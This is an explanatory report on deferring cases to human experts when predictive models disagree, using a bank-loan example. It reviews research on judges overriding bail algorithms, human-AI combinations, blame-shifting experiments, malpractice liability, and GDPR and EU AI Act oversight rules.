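Under deferral, a rule selects the cases that a human decides. In many courts, judges instead see every case and choose when to depart from an algorithm's advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic American city who decided 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 18% of its recommendations, including more than half of those to detain.

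Judges' accuracy is difficult to measure because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues used the fact that cases are assigned to judges more or less at random. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given risk score, so their cases help to show how defendants with such scores generally behave when released. The researchers could then estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as each judge did. Because the shares matched, a judge would not look less accurate just for being more lenient than the algorithm.

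On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen at random.

These results are a stronger warning against letting judges override an algorithm at will than against handing disputed cases to human experts. The algorithm is better than chance on ordinary defendants, so a judge whose overrides are no better than random makes decisions worse. Neither model beats chance on the bank's disputed applicants, so an officer who also did no better than chance would not reduce accuracy. But the study gives no evidence that the judges would have done better on cases where two models disagreed.

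The judges' working conditions may partly explain their poor record. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. They had little chance to learn anything new, although the report contained facts that the algorithm ignored, such as the defendant's housing and a detailed description of the charges.

The better judges differed from the weaker ones in how they used such facts. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the weaker judges to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address. They became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, even though that case gave them almost no information about the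 later defendants.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election, and so closer public scrutiny, became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, but misconduct hardly changed. The judges returned to their earlier behaviour soon afterwards.

### How much depends on which expert decides

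Some experts are worth consulting and others aren't, which an average can hide. One judge in ten improved on the algorithm, and about one radiologist in five was more accurate than the AI. The better and worse judges had similar years of service, demographics and political affiliations, so the bank may not be able to pick its best officers by experience. The one notable difference was that the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

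Researchers in this field combine several experts' opinions rather than relying on one. Jabbour and colleagues averaged the views of at least four physicians for each patient, and Agarwal and colleagues averaged those of five senior radiologists. The bank could likewise have three officers review each disputed applicant and follow the majority. If each officer is right 65% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be right about 72% of the time. Real officers share training and prejudices, so the gain would be smaller, and the bank would pay for three reviews instead of one.

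When a single officer decides, the outcome still depends partly on which officer the applicant happens to get. If two officers were each right 62% of the time, as people were in the wildlife experiment, and their mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 57 of the 120 disputed applicants.

### Is the expert still more accurate than the machine?

People who recommend human review often assume the human is the better judge. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations.

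The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. When people were more accurate, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one of the experiments, people classified birds correctly 81% of the time, an AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 55% and the combination 69%.

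Meyer and colleagues' participants mostly wanted a human to settle disputes over fake reviews, but the hotel result gives little support for that preference. The people in the hotel experiment were not professional moderators, who may be better at spotting fakes. Still, their 55% accuracy on ordinary reviews was already close to chance, so it could not fall much further on disputed ones.

In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Only three experiments, which produced four results, divided the work in advance, as deferral does. Those combinations did slightly better than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.22 standard deviations, but with so few results the estimate is too imprecise to rely on.

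The participants also had little chance to improve. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only ten included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case. Combinations of human and AI tended to beat the better of the two alone when people got this feedback (by 0.12 standard deviations) and to fall short when they didn't (by 0.17). Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and no experiment varied feedback while keeping everything else the same. If feedback does help, loan officers get little of it, because they may wait years to learn whether a borrower repaid and never learn whether the people they refused would have.

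AI systems have improved since most of these experiments. The AI that outperformed 78% of the radiologists used an algorithm published in 2019. *Beyond autonomy*, an opinion article from 2026, reports that Google's more recent AMIE, a system that questions patients and proposes diagnoses, outperformed primary care physicians in diagnostic dialogue. The same article cites a Stanford study in which combining the best individual AI agents reduced diagnostic accuracy from 77.4% to 67.7%, so adding more agents does not guarantee a better answer either.

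An expert can be less accurate than the models overall and still improve decisions on the disputed cases. Suppose the bank's models are right about 90% of all applicants and the officer about 80%. Having her decide every application would lower accuracy, but if she is right about 65% of the disputed ones, asking her about those adds 18 correct decisions per 1,000 applicants. The bank should also compare her with a stronger third model. If that model is right about 70% of the disputed applicants, it adds 24 correct decisions, and the bank would need a reason other than accuracy to ask the officer.

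Sargeant and colleagues point out that in credit and criminal justice, human reviewers cannot observe the future outcome that the model is predicting. To predict it more accurately than a good model, they would therefore probably need facts that are missing from the records.

### Where deferral has helped

Some of the best evidence for deferral comes from the radiology experiment, even though AI assistance failed there. Radiologists working alone were less accurate than the AI overall, but more accurate when the AI was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that the best policy is to give some cases to the AI and others to a radiologist who mostly doesn't see its predictions. If missing a disease is harmful enough, about half of the cases should involve a human.

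There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. First, they concern cases where an AI was uncertain, which probably overlap with cases where two models disagree but are not the same. Second, accuracy was measured against the averaged opinion of five radiologists who had access to the clinical history, which may favour readers who think like radiologists. The results held under several other standards, but all of these also relied on radiologists' opinions.

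The physician Eric Topol and the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar similarly call for a clear separation between the roles of AI and radiologists in an editorial described by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025).

CoDoC, a system that Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues described in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, learns from past cases when to accept an AI's reading and when to defer to clinicians. On British mammograms, it reduced false alarms by 25% and clinicians' workload by 66% compared with existing British practice, without missing more cancers. In that practice, two people read each mammogram, and a further reader or a panel arbitrates if they disagree.

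CoDoC's results come from past records, so they rest on the assumption, tested by Jabbour and colleagues, that clinicians behave the same when they know an AI has deferred to them. If they don't, the real gain could be smaller. It could also be larger, since people in the wildlife experiment did better when they knew.

Arbitration in breast screening is a form of deferral, since an arbitrator decides when two readers disagree. If an AI replaces one of the readers, the arbitrator has to settle disagreements between a person and a machine, and can overrule the AI when it is right. This may happen often if arbitrators give the AI's evidence too little weight, as radiologists did in the chest X-ray experiment.

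In cancer screening, an arbitrator can be right on more than half of the disputed cases and still perform poorly. Suppose two readers disagree about 100 women, of whom ten have cancer. An arbitrator who cleared all 100 would be right 90% of the time but miss every cancer. Hospitals therefore also need to know how many cancers the arbitrator catches and how many healthy women she recalls.

To find out whether its officers pass the test, a bank would have to measure their accuracy on disputed applicants. It would need about 200 disputed cases with known outcomes to distinguish an officer who is right 60% of the time from a coin toss, and about 800 for one who is right 55% of the time. It would also have to lend to some people the officer would have refused, or assign files to officers at random and estimate the missing outcomes, as Angelova and colleagues did.

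## When is handing a case to a human seen as avoiding responsibility?

A loan officer who is right about 70% of the 120 disputed applicants does better than either model but still gets 36 wrong. When one of the 36 complains, somebody has to answer for the mistake, and critics suspect that this is why the bank involved her. They may accuse the bank of blame-shifting, which means passing hard cases to the officer so that she takes the blame for them. They may also accuse it of token review, in which she only confirms a machine's answer and nobody has really decided the case.

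A review can be a formality without the reviewer being a scapegoat, and vice versa. A bank officer who judges every file with care is still a scapegoat if the bank sends her files that nobody could judge well, while one who approves whatever the software suggests may never be blamed. Fixing one problem can also worsen the other. Giving the officer more power makes her review less of a formality, but it also makes it easier for the bank to tell an angry applicant that the decision was hers.

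When the system defers, it withholds its prediction, so the officer has nothing to confirm and her review is fairly hard to dismiss as a token one. Deferral is more open to the criticism that it shifts blame, because it sends her the cases where mistakes are most likely.

### The nearest human

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gives the best-known account of misplaced blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation even if nobody planned it.

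One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which was over the Atlantic in 2009 when ice blocked its airspeed sensors. The autopilot could not work without them, so it passed control to the pilots, and the protections that normally prevent a stall shut off too. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, which is the wrong response to a stall. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The plane's angle became so extreme that the stall warning cut out, and it came back whenever a pilot lowered the nose, so the right action seemed to set off the alarm. The plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

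The French investigators listed several causes, including the feedback the system gave and the crew's training, but American news reports led with the pilots' role. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them. Elish also points out that, under certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so by that standard only the pilots could have failed.

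The bank's records can have a similar effect. Once the system passes the disputed cases to the officer, its error rate covers only the other 880, of which it gets 40 wrong (4.5%). The officer gets 36 of her 120 wrong (30%). Someone comparing only these error rates could conclude that the software is excellent and the officer is poor, even though model A would have got 60 of her cases wrong.

Elish's evidence is a handful of accidents and their press coverage, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Plaintiffs and journalists blamed the machine and its maker. The technicians could not have known that anything was wrong, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. A wrongly refused loan also comes to light slowly,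 if at all, so newspapers are unlikely to criticize the loan officer, and a bad performance review is a more realistic risk.

Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since a machine can't be, but she objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and not the designer's. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) cites contrary evidence from experiments in which people found less fault with humans who monitored an AI than with humans who worked alone. Elish's argument also applies only where the operator had little control. A loan officer who has a week, a telephone and full authority to lend deserves blame if she refuses an applicant without reading the file.

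### What oversight policies promise

Green's main concern in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) is token review. Green examined 41 policy documents, mostly passed or proposed laws. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, some require that a human be able to depart from the machine's advice, and some require "meaningful" oversight, though none of these defines it.

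Green's first objection is that people mostly can't do what these policies require. They follow an algorithm's bad advice, a tendency called automation bias, and they also reject good advice. Police in London, for example, thought a live facial recognition system's matches were right three times as often as they actually were. Explaining how an algorithm works doesn't reliably help, and in some studies it made people trust wrong answers more.

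The second objection is that if oversight doesn't work, requiring it makes bad systems look safe, and officials adopt them without having to defend them. Responsibility also moves from the managers who chose the system to the staff who operate it. Austria's public employment service praised the precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get. When the public objected, the service called it just a "second opinion" that a human reviews.

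Green finds the same difficulty in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score that never changes a sentence can't improve sentencing, so there would be no reason to use it.

Much of Green's case against oversight doesn't carry over to disputed cases. Green stresses that agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than people, and then ask the same people to correct them. On the bank's disputed applicants, neither model predicts better than a coin toss, and under deferral the officer doesn't have to decide whether to trust one. Green proposes that humans decide alone when the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs discretion, which describes many disputed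 cases fairly well. Green also cites some contrary evidence on ordinary cases, from a study in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of a child-welfare tool's errors.

The objection about legitimacy does apply here. A bank that advertises human review of every uncertain case may quiet complaints about a system that decides most applications without review, including the 40 that both models get wrong. Green adds that effective oversight would make this worse in one respect, because a well-supervised system is harder to oppose even when the agency should never have adopted it.

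### Two cases where the safeguard did little

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. A preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly, according to Elish. The car was a modified Volvo, and its automatic braking was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The driver was looking down until just before the impact. Within days, Tempe's police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges.

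The driver had full authority to brake, but this was of little use because she had to watch a machine for hours and then react within seconds. She failed at her job, and the report cited that failure too. But Uber had disabled an automatic safeguard and relied on her attention instead.

The other case is from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. Green calls it the first known arrest of this kind in the United States. As a human safeguard, detectives were supposed to investigate before acting on a match. Afterwards, the companies behind the software blamed the investigators, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The police chief also blamed the investigation rather than the technology, although, according to Green, the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

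Both criticisms apply to Detroit, where the review was a formality and the reviewers then took the blame for a system their superiors had chosen. These facts come from press reports and the police chief's statements, not from a court or an inquiry. Some of the blame was fair, because the detectives had more time than the Uber driver and Green accepts that they could have investigated properly. But the discipline did not cover the decision to use the software.

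### Does delegation shift blame?

Economists have measured blame by letting people take money from one another as punishment. In the main version of the experiment in *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012), 144 Swiss students played in groups of four. Player A could split 20 points fairly, with five for each player, or unfairly, with nine each for A and B and one each for the other two. A could also let B choose between the same two splits. One of the other two players could then give up a point to take up to seven from the rest of the group.

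The table shows the average number of points that players took from A and B after an unfair split. The last row comes from a separate version with 132 students, in which A could leave the choice to a die but not to B.

| How the unfair split came about | Taken from A | Taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| A let B choose, and B chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A left it to a die | 2.98 | 0.68 |

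A avoided more than two thirds of the punishment by handing over the choice. Players seemed to expect this, since only 17% of them delegated when nobody could punish, compared with 56% when somebody could. In a version with ten rounds, the punishers never learned to recognise the tactic, and delegation rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

Leaving the choice to a die protected A much less than leaving it to a person. A bank that cared only about its reputation would therefore have a reason to prefer an officer to a lottery, however well or badly she judged the cases.

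Bartling and Fischbacher also propose a formula for how much responsibility each player bears. Let *p* be the chance of the unfair result before anybody acts and *q* the chance once A has delegated. If B then chooses the unfair result, the shares are

A: (*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)  and  B: (1 − *q*) / (1 − *p*).

If delegating did not raise the chance at all, B bears all the responsibility. This measure predicted punishment better than measures based on how unequal the result was or how unkind the player meant to be.

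Suppose an applicant would face a 50% chance of refusal if the bank picked one of its two models at random. The bank instead sends her to an officer who refuses 60% of disputed applicants, and the officer refuses her. Under the formula, the bank's share is 0.1/0.5, or 20%, and the officer's is 80%. If the officer refused only half of such applicants, the bank's share would be zero. The formula ignores how much time the officer had, what the officer could find out and who designed the process, which matter most to Elish and Green. If ordinary people assign blame in roughly this way, they will tend to overlook these factors too.

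People may blame a delegate even when she had no good option. In *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl and Grossman, 2013), the first player could delegate to an intermediary who could choose only between two unfair splits. Players punished the intermediary more than when the first player chose an unfair split directly, and they punished the first player less. The extra punishment of the intermediary disappeared when she could only trigger a random draw. This is the closest laboratory parallel to the moral crumple zone, and it suggests that even a small choice that cannot make the outcome fair is enough to attract blame.

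These games give people more reason to be suspicious of delegation than a bank does. A usually delegates to gain at other people's expense, and B shares the profit, whereas a loan officer gains nothing by refusing someone. *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?* objects that an unequal split of money is only an indirect measure of wrongdoing. The games show that blame can shift to a delegate, but not that people see every handover as an attempt to shift it.

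Outside such games, people also tend to hand choices they dislike to someone else. Northeastern University's *New research explores why people ‘pass the buck’* describes experiments by Mary Steffel and colleagues, published in 2016, on choices about such things as hotels, meals and business. People were two or three times as likely to delegate an unappealing choice when it was for somebody else as when it was for themselves. According to the World Economic Forum's *Delegation dilemma* (2016), they delegated only to someone of equal or higher status who would be officially responsible for the result. The delegate's expertise mattered less, and its *With great power, comes great responsibility* (2016) reports that people would delegate even to someone with no relevant expertise.

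Steffel's participants avoided handing decisions to subordinates because they expected to get the blame anyway. A bank that refers disputed loans to a junior clerk behaves differently, and Elish's examples suggest that large organisations may not share the participants' worry.

### Passing decisions to machines

In other experiments, people could hand decisions to a machine. In *Rage against the machine*, Gogoll and Uhl (2018) found that people hesitated to give a machine tasks that affected somebody else, and that observers were rather critical of those who handed such tasks over. Neither distrust of the machine nor doubts about its usefulness explained this.

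Feier and colleagues later compared human and machine delegates. Participants solved ten logic puzzles and could let either their own score or a delegate's determine another player's pay. The delegate was either another participant or an algorithm programmed to perform equally well. Whether the delegate was a person or a machine made no difference when it did well, but when it did badly, the affected players punished the delegator less if it was a machine. Participants don't seem to have expected this, because they did not delegate to the machine significantly more often.

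In a newer and larger pair of experiments, Hüholt and Szech gave 5,639 people a real moral decision, and people delegated it significantly more often when the delegate was an AI than when it was a human. The reluctance that Gogoll and Uhl observed may have faded as AI became familiar, or it may depend on the task. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, found that sharing a decision with a machine instead of a person made no difference to how responsible or guilty people felt.

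None of these studies tested what the bank does. Bartling and Fischbacher, Oexl and Grossman, and Steffel and colleagues studied people who passed decisions to other people, except in the version with a die. Gogoll and Uhl, Feier and colleagues, and Hüholt and Szech studied people who passed decisions to machines. No published experiment appears to have measured whom people blame when a case goes to a human because a machine is uncertain. *Algorithms as partners in crime*, by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, did let humans correct a machine, but it examined whether they would prevent unethical decisions, not who would be blamed for them.

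If Feier and colleagues' result holds for institutions, it weakens the charge that managers hand over cases to shift blame. A manager who wants to escape punishment for bad decisions would do better to leave the decisions to the software than to bring in an officer. But the bank already uses software, and we can't tell from the existing experiments whether adding an officer would shift the remaining blame away from its managers.

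### The radiologist who disagreed with the AI

Studies of mock jurors, who read about an invented lawsuit and decide it, come closer to the officer's position. The lawsuits involve a human who made a decision after seeing an AI's output, as under selective friction. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues with more than 1,300 people. The experiment used two lawsuits, one of them about a radiologist who had missed bleeding in a patient's brain.

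| What the mock jurors read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About a third |
| The AI found the bleeding | Nearly 75% |

People judged the same mistake by a radiologist much more harshly when an AI had been right, and more leniently when the AI had been wrong and there was evidence that such errors happen.

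In a follow-up with 282 people, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the AI always found the bleeding. When the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 75% of jurors sided with the patient. When the radiologist had also read the scan beforehand without the AI, 53% did, close to the figure for no AI in the earlier experiment. Jurors may have valued the independent first opinion or just the second look, but the design can't distinguish between these explanations.

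Doctors face a similar penalty for treatment decisions. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reused a scenario that *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) had tested on 2,000 Americans. In the scenario, a doctor follows or rejects an AI's advice and gives a cancer patient either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one. The patient is always harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

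| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 Americans | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 1,358 Germans | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | About 6.1 | 5.31 |

The Americans rated the doctor 0.42 points lower when she went against the AI, whichever dose she gave. The German public rated her significantly lower for disagreeing only when she gave the standard dose, and the German physicians only when she gave the unusual one. All the averages are above the midpoint, so most people were not inclined to condemn the doctor. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that fear of lawsuits need not stop doctors from following AI advice.

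The same figures give a reviewer a reason not to disagree with the AI. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says that radiologists face pressure to go along with AI because the consequences of disagreeing and being wrong are too serious. Patients then undergo unnecessary scans and tests. Blame can therefore lead to token review, in which staff confirm the AI's output because their institution punishes them for overruling it.

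When the two models disagree in this example, one of them is always right. In each of the 36 cases the officer gets wrong, she has therefore contradicted a model that was right, as the radiologist did when 75% of jurors sided with the patient. But she has also agreed with the other model, which is equally accurate. In court, an applicant's lawyer would present the model she contradicted, and the bank's lawyer would present the one she agreed with. Researchers do not appear to have tested how jurors react to seeing both, but her defence depends on a record that the models disagreed.

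### What makes a handover fair or evasive

The table lists conditions that should affect whether people see a handover as fair. "Tested" means that an experiment varied something close to the condition. None of these experiments involved disagreement between two models.

| Condition | Status |
|---|---|
| The officer has authority to decide either way | Tested |
| She has enough time | Inferred |
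| She can get information the models lack | Inferred |
| She knows that the models disagreed | Inferred |
| A named manager answers for the threshold | Only argued |
| The applicant gets reasons | Tested for algorithms' decisions, inferred for officers' |
| The bank fixes the causes of disagreement | Only argued |

The evidence is strongest that the human's authority to decide matters. In Yurrita and colleagues' study of illegal holiday rentals, people rated the process as much fairer when a civil servant made the decision than when the AI did. But Oexl and Grossman's study of a powerless intermediary suggests that observers don't always notice when someone has no real authority. A bank could therefore satisfy the public with an officer who can decide only when to refuse an application.

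The argument that the human needs enough time rests mainly on accidents such as Flight 447 and the Uber crash, where people had minutes or seconds to respond. If managers allowed three minutes for each disputed file instead of half an hour, the officer would not have time to phone an employer. She would have only the facts the models already had, and might put her name to the decision without contributing anything to it.

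Knowing about the disagreement changes what a sensible officer should do. If she sees only model A's refusal and knows that A is right 90% of the time, she has good reason to confirm it. If she also knows that an equally accurate model would have accepted the applicant, she has no reason to favour A. The bank can tell her this without revealing which model gave which answer, so that neither prediction sways her. Mock jurors were more lenient towards the radiologist who read the scan twice, which is another reason for her to record her own view before seeing any prediction. She will always agree with one of the two models, so managers who want to detect token review should check whether she nearly always sides with the same one.

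Someone also sets the level of disagreement that sends a file to the officer and the number of files she gets. She can answer for her judgement of an applicant but not for those choices. Green proposes that before a government agency uses any algorithm, it publish a written case for it, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and wait for public approval. A bank could at least name an executive who answers for the threshold and the workload. Bartling and Fischbacher's results suggest that the public won't blame that executive otherwise, because punishers mostly spared the person who delegated. Steffel's participants were less willing to delegate when they stayed officially responsible, so naming someone might also discourage referrals made only to escape blame, along with some useful ones.

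In the loan study by Yurrita and colleagues, people felt better informed when an algorithm's decision was explained, but this doesn't show how applicants would respond to an officer's reasons. It probably matters whether the reasons are her own. In *Shifting blame?*, Garofalo and Rott found that when there was room to shift blame and a spokesperson announced someone else's unfair decision, recipients punished both the spokesperson and the decision-maker more. They attribute this to how spokespersons delivered the news. An officer who politely passes on a model's refusal may therefore leave an applicant angrier than an automatic letter would.

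The last condition distinguishes handing cases to officers as a temporary remedy from doing so as a permanent excuse. If the models keep disagreeing about seasonal workers because the application form has no space for next year's contract, officers will make the same phone call hundreds of times. Green argues that an agency whose algorithm ignores something essential should correct the algorithm or stop using it, rather than rely on staff to compensate. The bank can't prevent every disagreement, but it can log what officers learn and change the form when the same missing fact keeps deciding cases. The number of disagreements is a poor measure of progress because the bank could reduce it to zero by deleting model B.

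## What does the law require when only some cases go to a human?

When a bank refers its 120 disputed applicants to a loan officer, it leaves the other 880 to its models. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, is mainly concerned with the 880. Article 22 restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the applicant has explicitly agreed.

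### What counts as human involvement?

If the bank relies on a contract or on consent, Article 22 entitles the applicant to obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision, whether or not two models disagree about her. The right therefore covers people whom a referral rule misses, such as an applicant whom both models wrongly refuse, but they have to know about it and ask.

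A decision can fall under Article 22 even if a human signs off on it. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells lenders scores predicting whether people will repay. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain a score that in effect settled the application, and the lender would not have known how to explain it.

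The ruling concerned a score from an outside agency, but similar reasoning could apply to a bank whose officers refuse nearly everyone the bank's own software marks as a bad risk. Deferral is safer on this point, because an officer who never sees the models' predictions can't draw strongly on them.

British law has become more permissive. The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the rules on automated decisions. Sargeant and colleagues explain that a lender may now make fully automated decisions by default, unless the decisions rely on special categories of personal data such as ethnicity or health. The lender must tell applicants about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Sargeant and colleagues think the default covers most credit decisions and most predictions of reoffending. That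 is doubtful for predictions that use mental health records, which they mention as a possible source, because those records are health data.

The British safeguards apply only when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. On a natural reading, a reviewer's involvement is meaningful if she has the authority, information and time to change the result, but the Act leaves the definition to ministers. Sargeant and colleagues worry that a firm could escape the safeguards by adding a reviewer who changes nothing. They recommend logging how uncertain the model was, whether the reviewer agreed with its output, and why.

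Even a careful referral can leave an applicant with fewer rights. An applicant refused by both models has a legal right to contest the refusal, but one refused by an officer after the models disagree has no such right under these provisions, because a human made the decision. The British amendments also limit the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" to automated decisions. A bank that wants to treat referred applicants no worse than the others would have to offer them reasons and an appeal voluntarily.

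The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" uses, which include credit scoring that can deny people a loan, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in any particular situation, and stop the system. Developers must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, though awareness may not prevent it.

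Article 14 doesn't require a person to review every decision, so referring disputed cases could be one way to provide oversight. It probably wouldn't be enough alone, because it gives nobody a way to notice mistakes the models agree on. The Act sets a number of reviewers for one use, remote identification from biometric data such as faces, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule for policing and border control.

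The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing, but not as the only basis for a sentence, and required five written warnings with each report. Two of the warnings are that the tool is proprietary, so nobody outside the company can learn how it calculates the scores, and that studies have questioned whether it labels too many minority offenders as high risk.

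These warnings are selective friction, because the judge sees the score along with a caution about it. Sargeant and colleagues expect the warnings to have little effect, because judges have limited ability to evaluate such tools and a score they have already seen can anchor their judgement.

Some states let people challenge automated decisions, though not necessarily before a human. Minnesota's consumer privacy law, in force since July 2025, lets residents question the result of automated profiling that has significant effects on them. If the result relied on wrong data, they can have the data corrected and the decision reconsidered. The law doesn't require a human to reconsider the decision, and it exempts most banks.

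### Which duties apply now?

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to start applying in August 2026. A month before, the EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to its preamble, the postponement was due to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The table shows the position in December 2026.

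| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Already apply |
| UK rules on automated decisions, as amended in 2025 | Already apply |
| AI Act duties for credit scoring, recruitment, education and criminal justice | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act duties for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

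Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that these dates are fixed, regardless of when the standards appear. Some parts of the Act already apply, including its bans on practices such as social scoring and its duty to inform people that they are dealing with an AI system, but none of these requires a bank to have anyone oversee its credit model. For now, an EU applicant who wants a human to look at her case has to rely mainly on Article 22.

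If a private firm's high-risk system is already in use before the relevant date, the new duties apply only if its design later changes significantly. A bank that starts using its models in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for years. It is unclear whether retraining counts as a significant change. The bank could argue that a model retrained on newer records has the same design, even though it may give many applicants the opposite answer.

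Article 22 may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it in a separate package on data protection. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the European digital rights network EDRi, reports that an early compromise text in the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, talks will begin once the European Parliament has settled its position. The present Article 22 remains in force until the Parliament and the Council agree.

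### Must anyone disclose that the models disagreed?

Neither Article 22 nor Article 14 mentions equally accurate models that give different answers. Karolin Frohnapfel and colleagues argue in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that the Act's accuracy rules are still relevant to the problem.

Their argument starts from Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" without defining accuracy. In its instructions to the bodies writing the technical standards, the Commission describes accuracy as a system's ability to perform the task it was designed for. It warns against confusing this with statistical accuracy, the share of answers that are right.

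Two other provisions concern a system's accuracy for particular people. Under Article 11 and Annex IV, the developer's technical documentation for the authorities must cover accuracy for "specific persons". Article 13 requires the developer to give similar information to organisations that use the system "when appropriate". Frohnapfel and colleagues reason that if equally accurate models make opposite predictions about someone, none of them is reliable for that person, however accurate they are overall. Measuring the disagreement would therefore be one way to report performance for that person.

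This is a scholarly reading of provisions that don't yet apply, and no court has ruled on it. Its weakest point is its reliance on the phrase "specific persons". In both provisions the Act continues "or groups of persons", which the paper doesn't quote. A developer could argue that reporting accuracy separately for men and women, or for different age groups, meets the requirement.

Frohnapfel and colleagues also acknowledge that the Act has no criteria for choosing which individuals to assess, and that a developer that sells its system to a bank can't know who will apply there. They therefore suggest that developers give the bank a tool to check every applicant for disagreement. In practice the technical standards will probably settle the matter, because authorities presume that a system that meets them complies with the Act. It is not yet clear whether the standards will cover individuals.

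A report based on disagreement would also present the 40 applicants whom both of the bank's models misjudge as safe cases.

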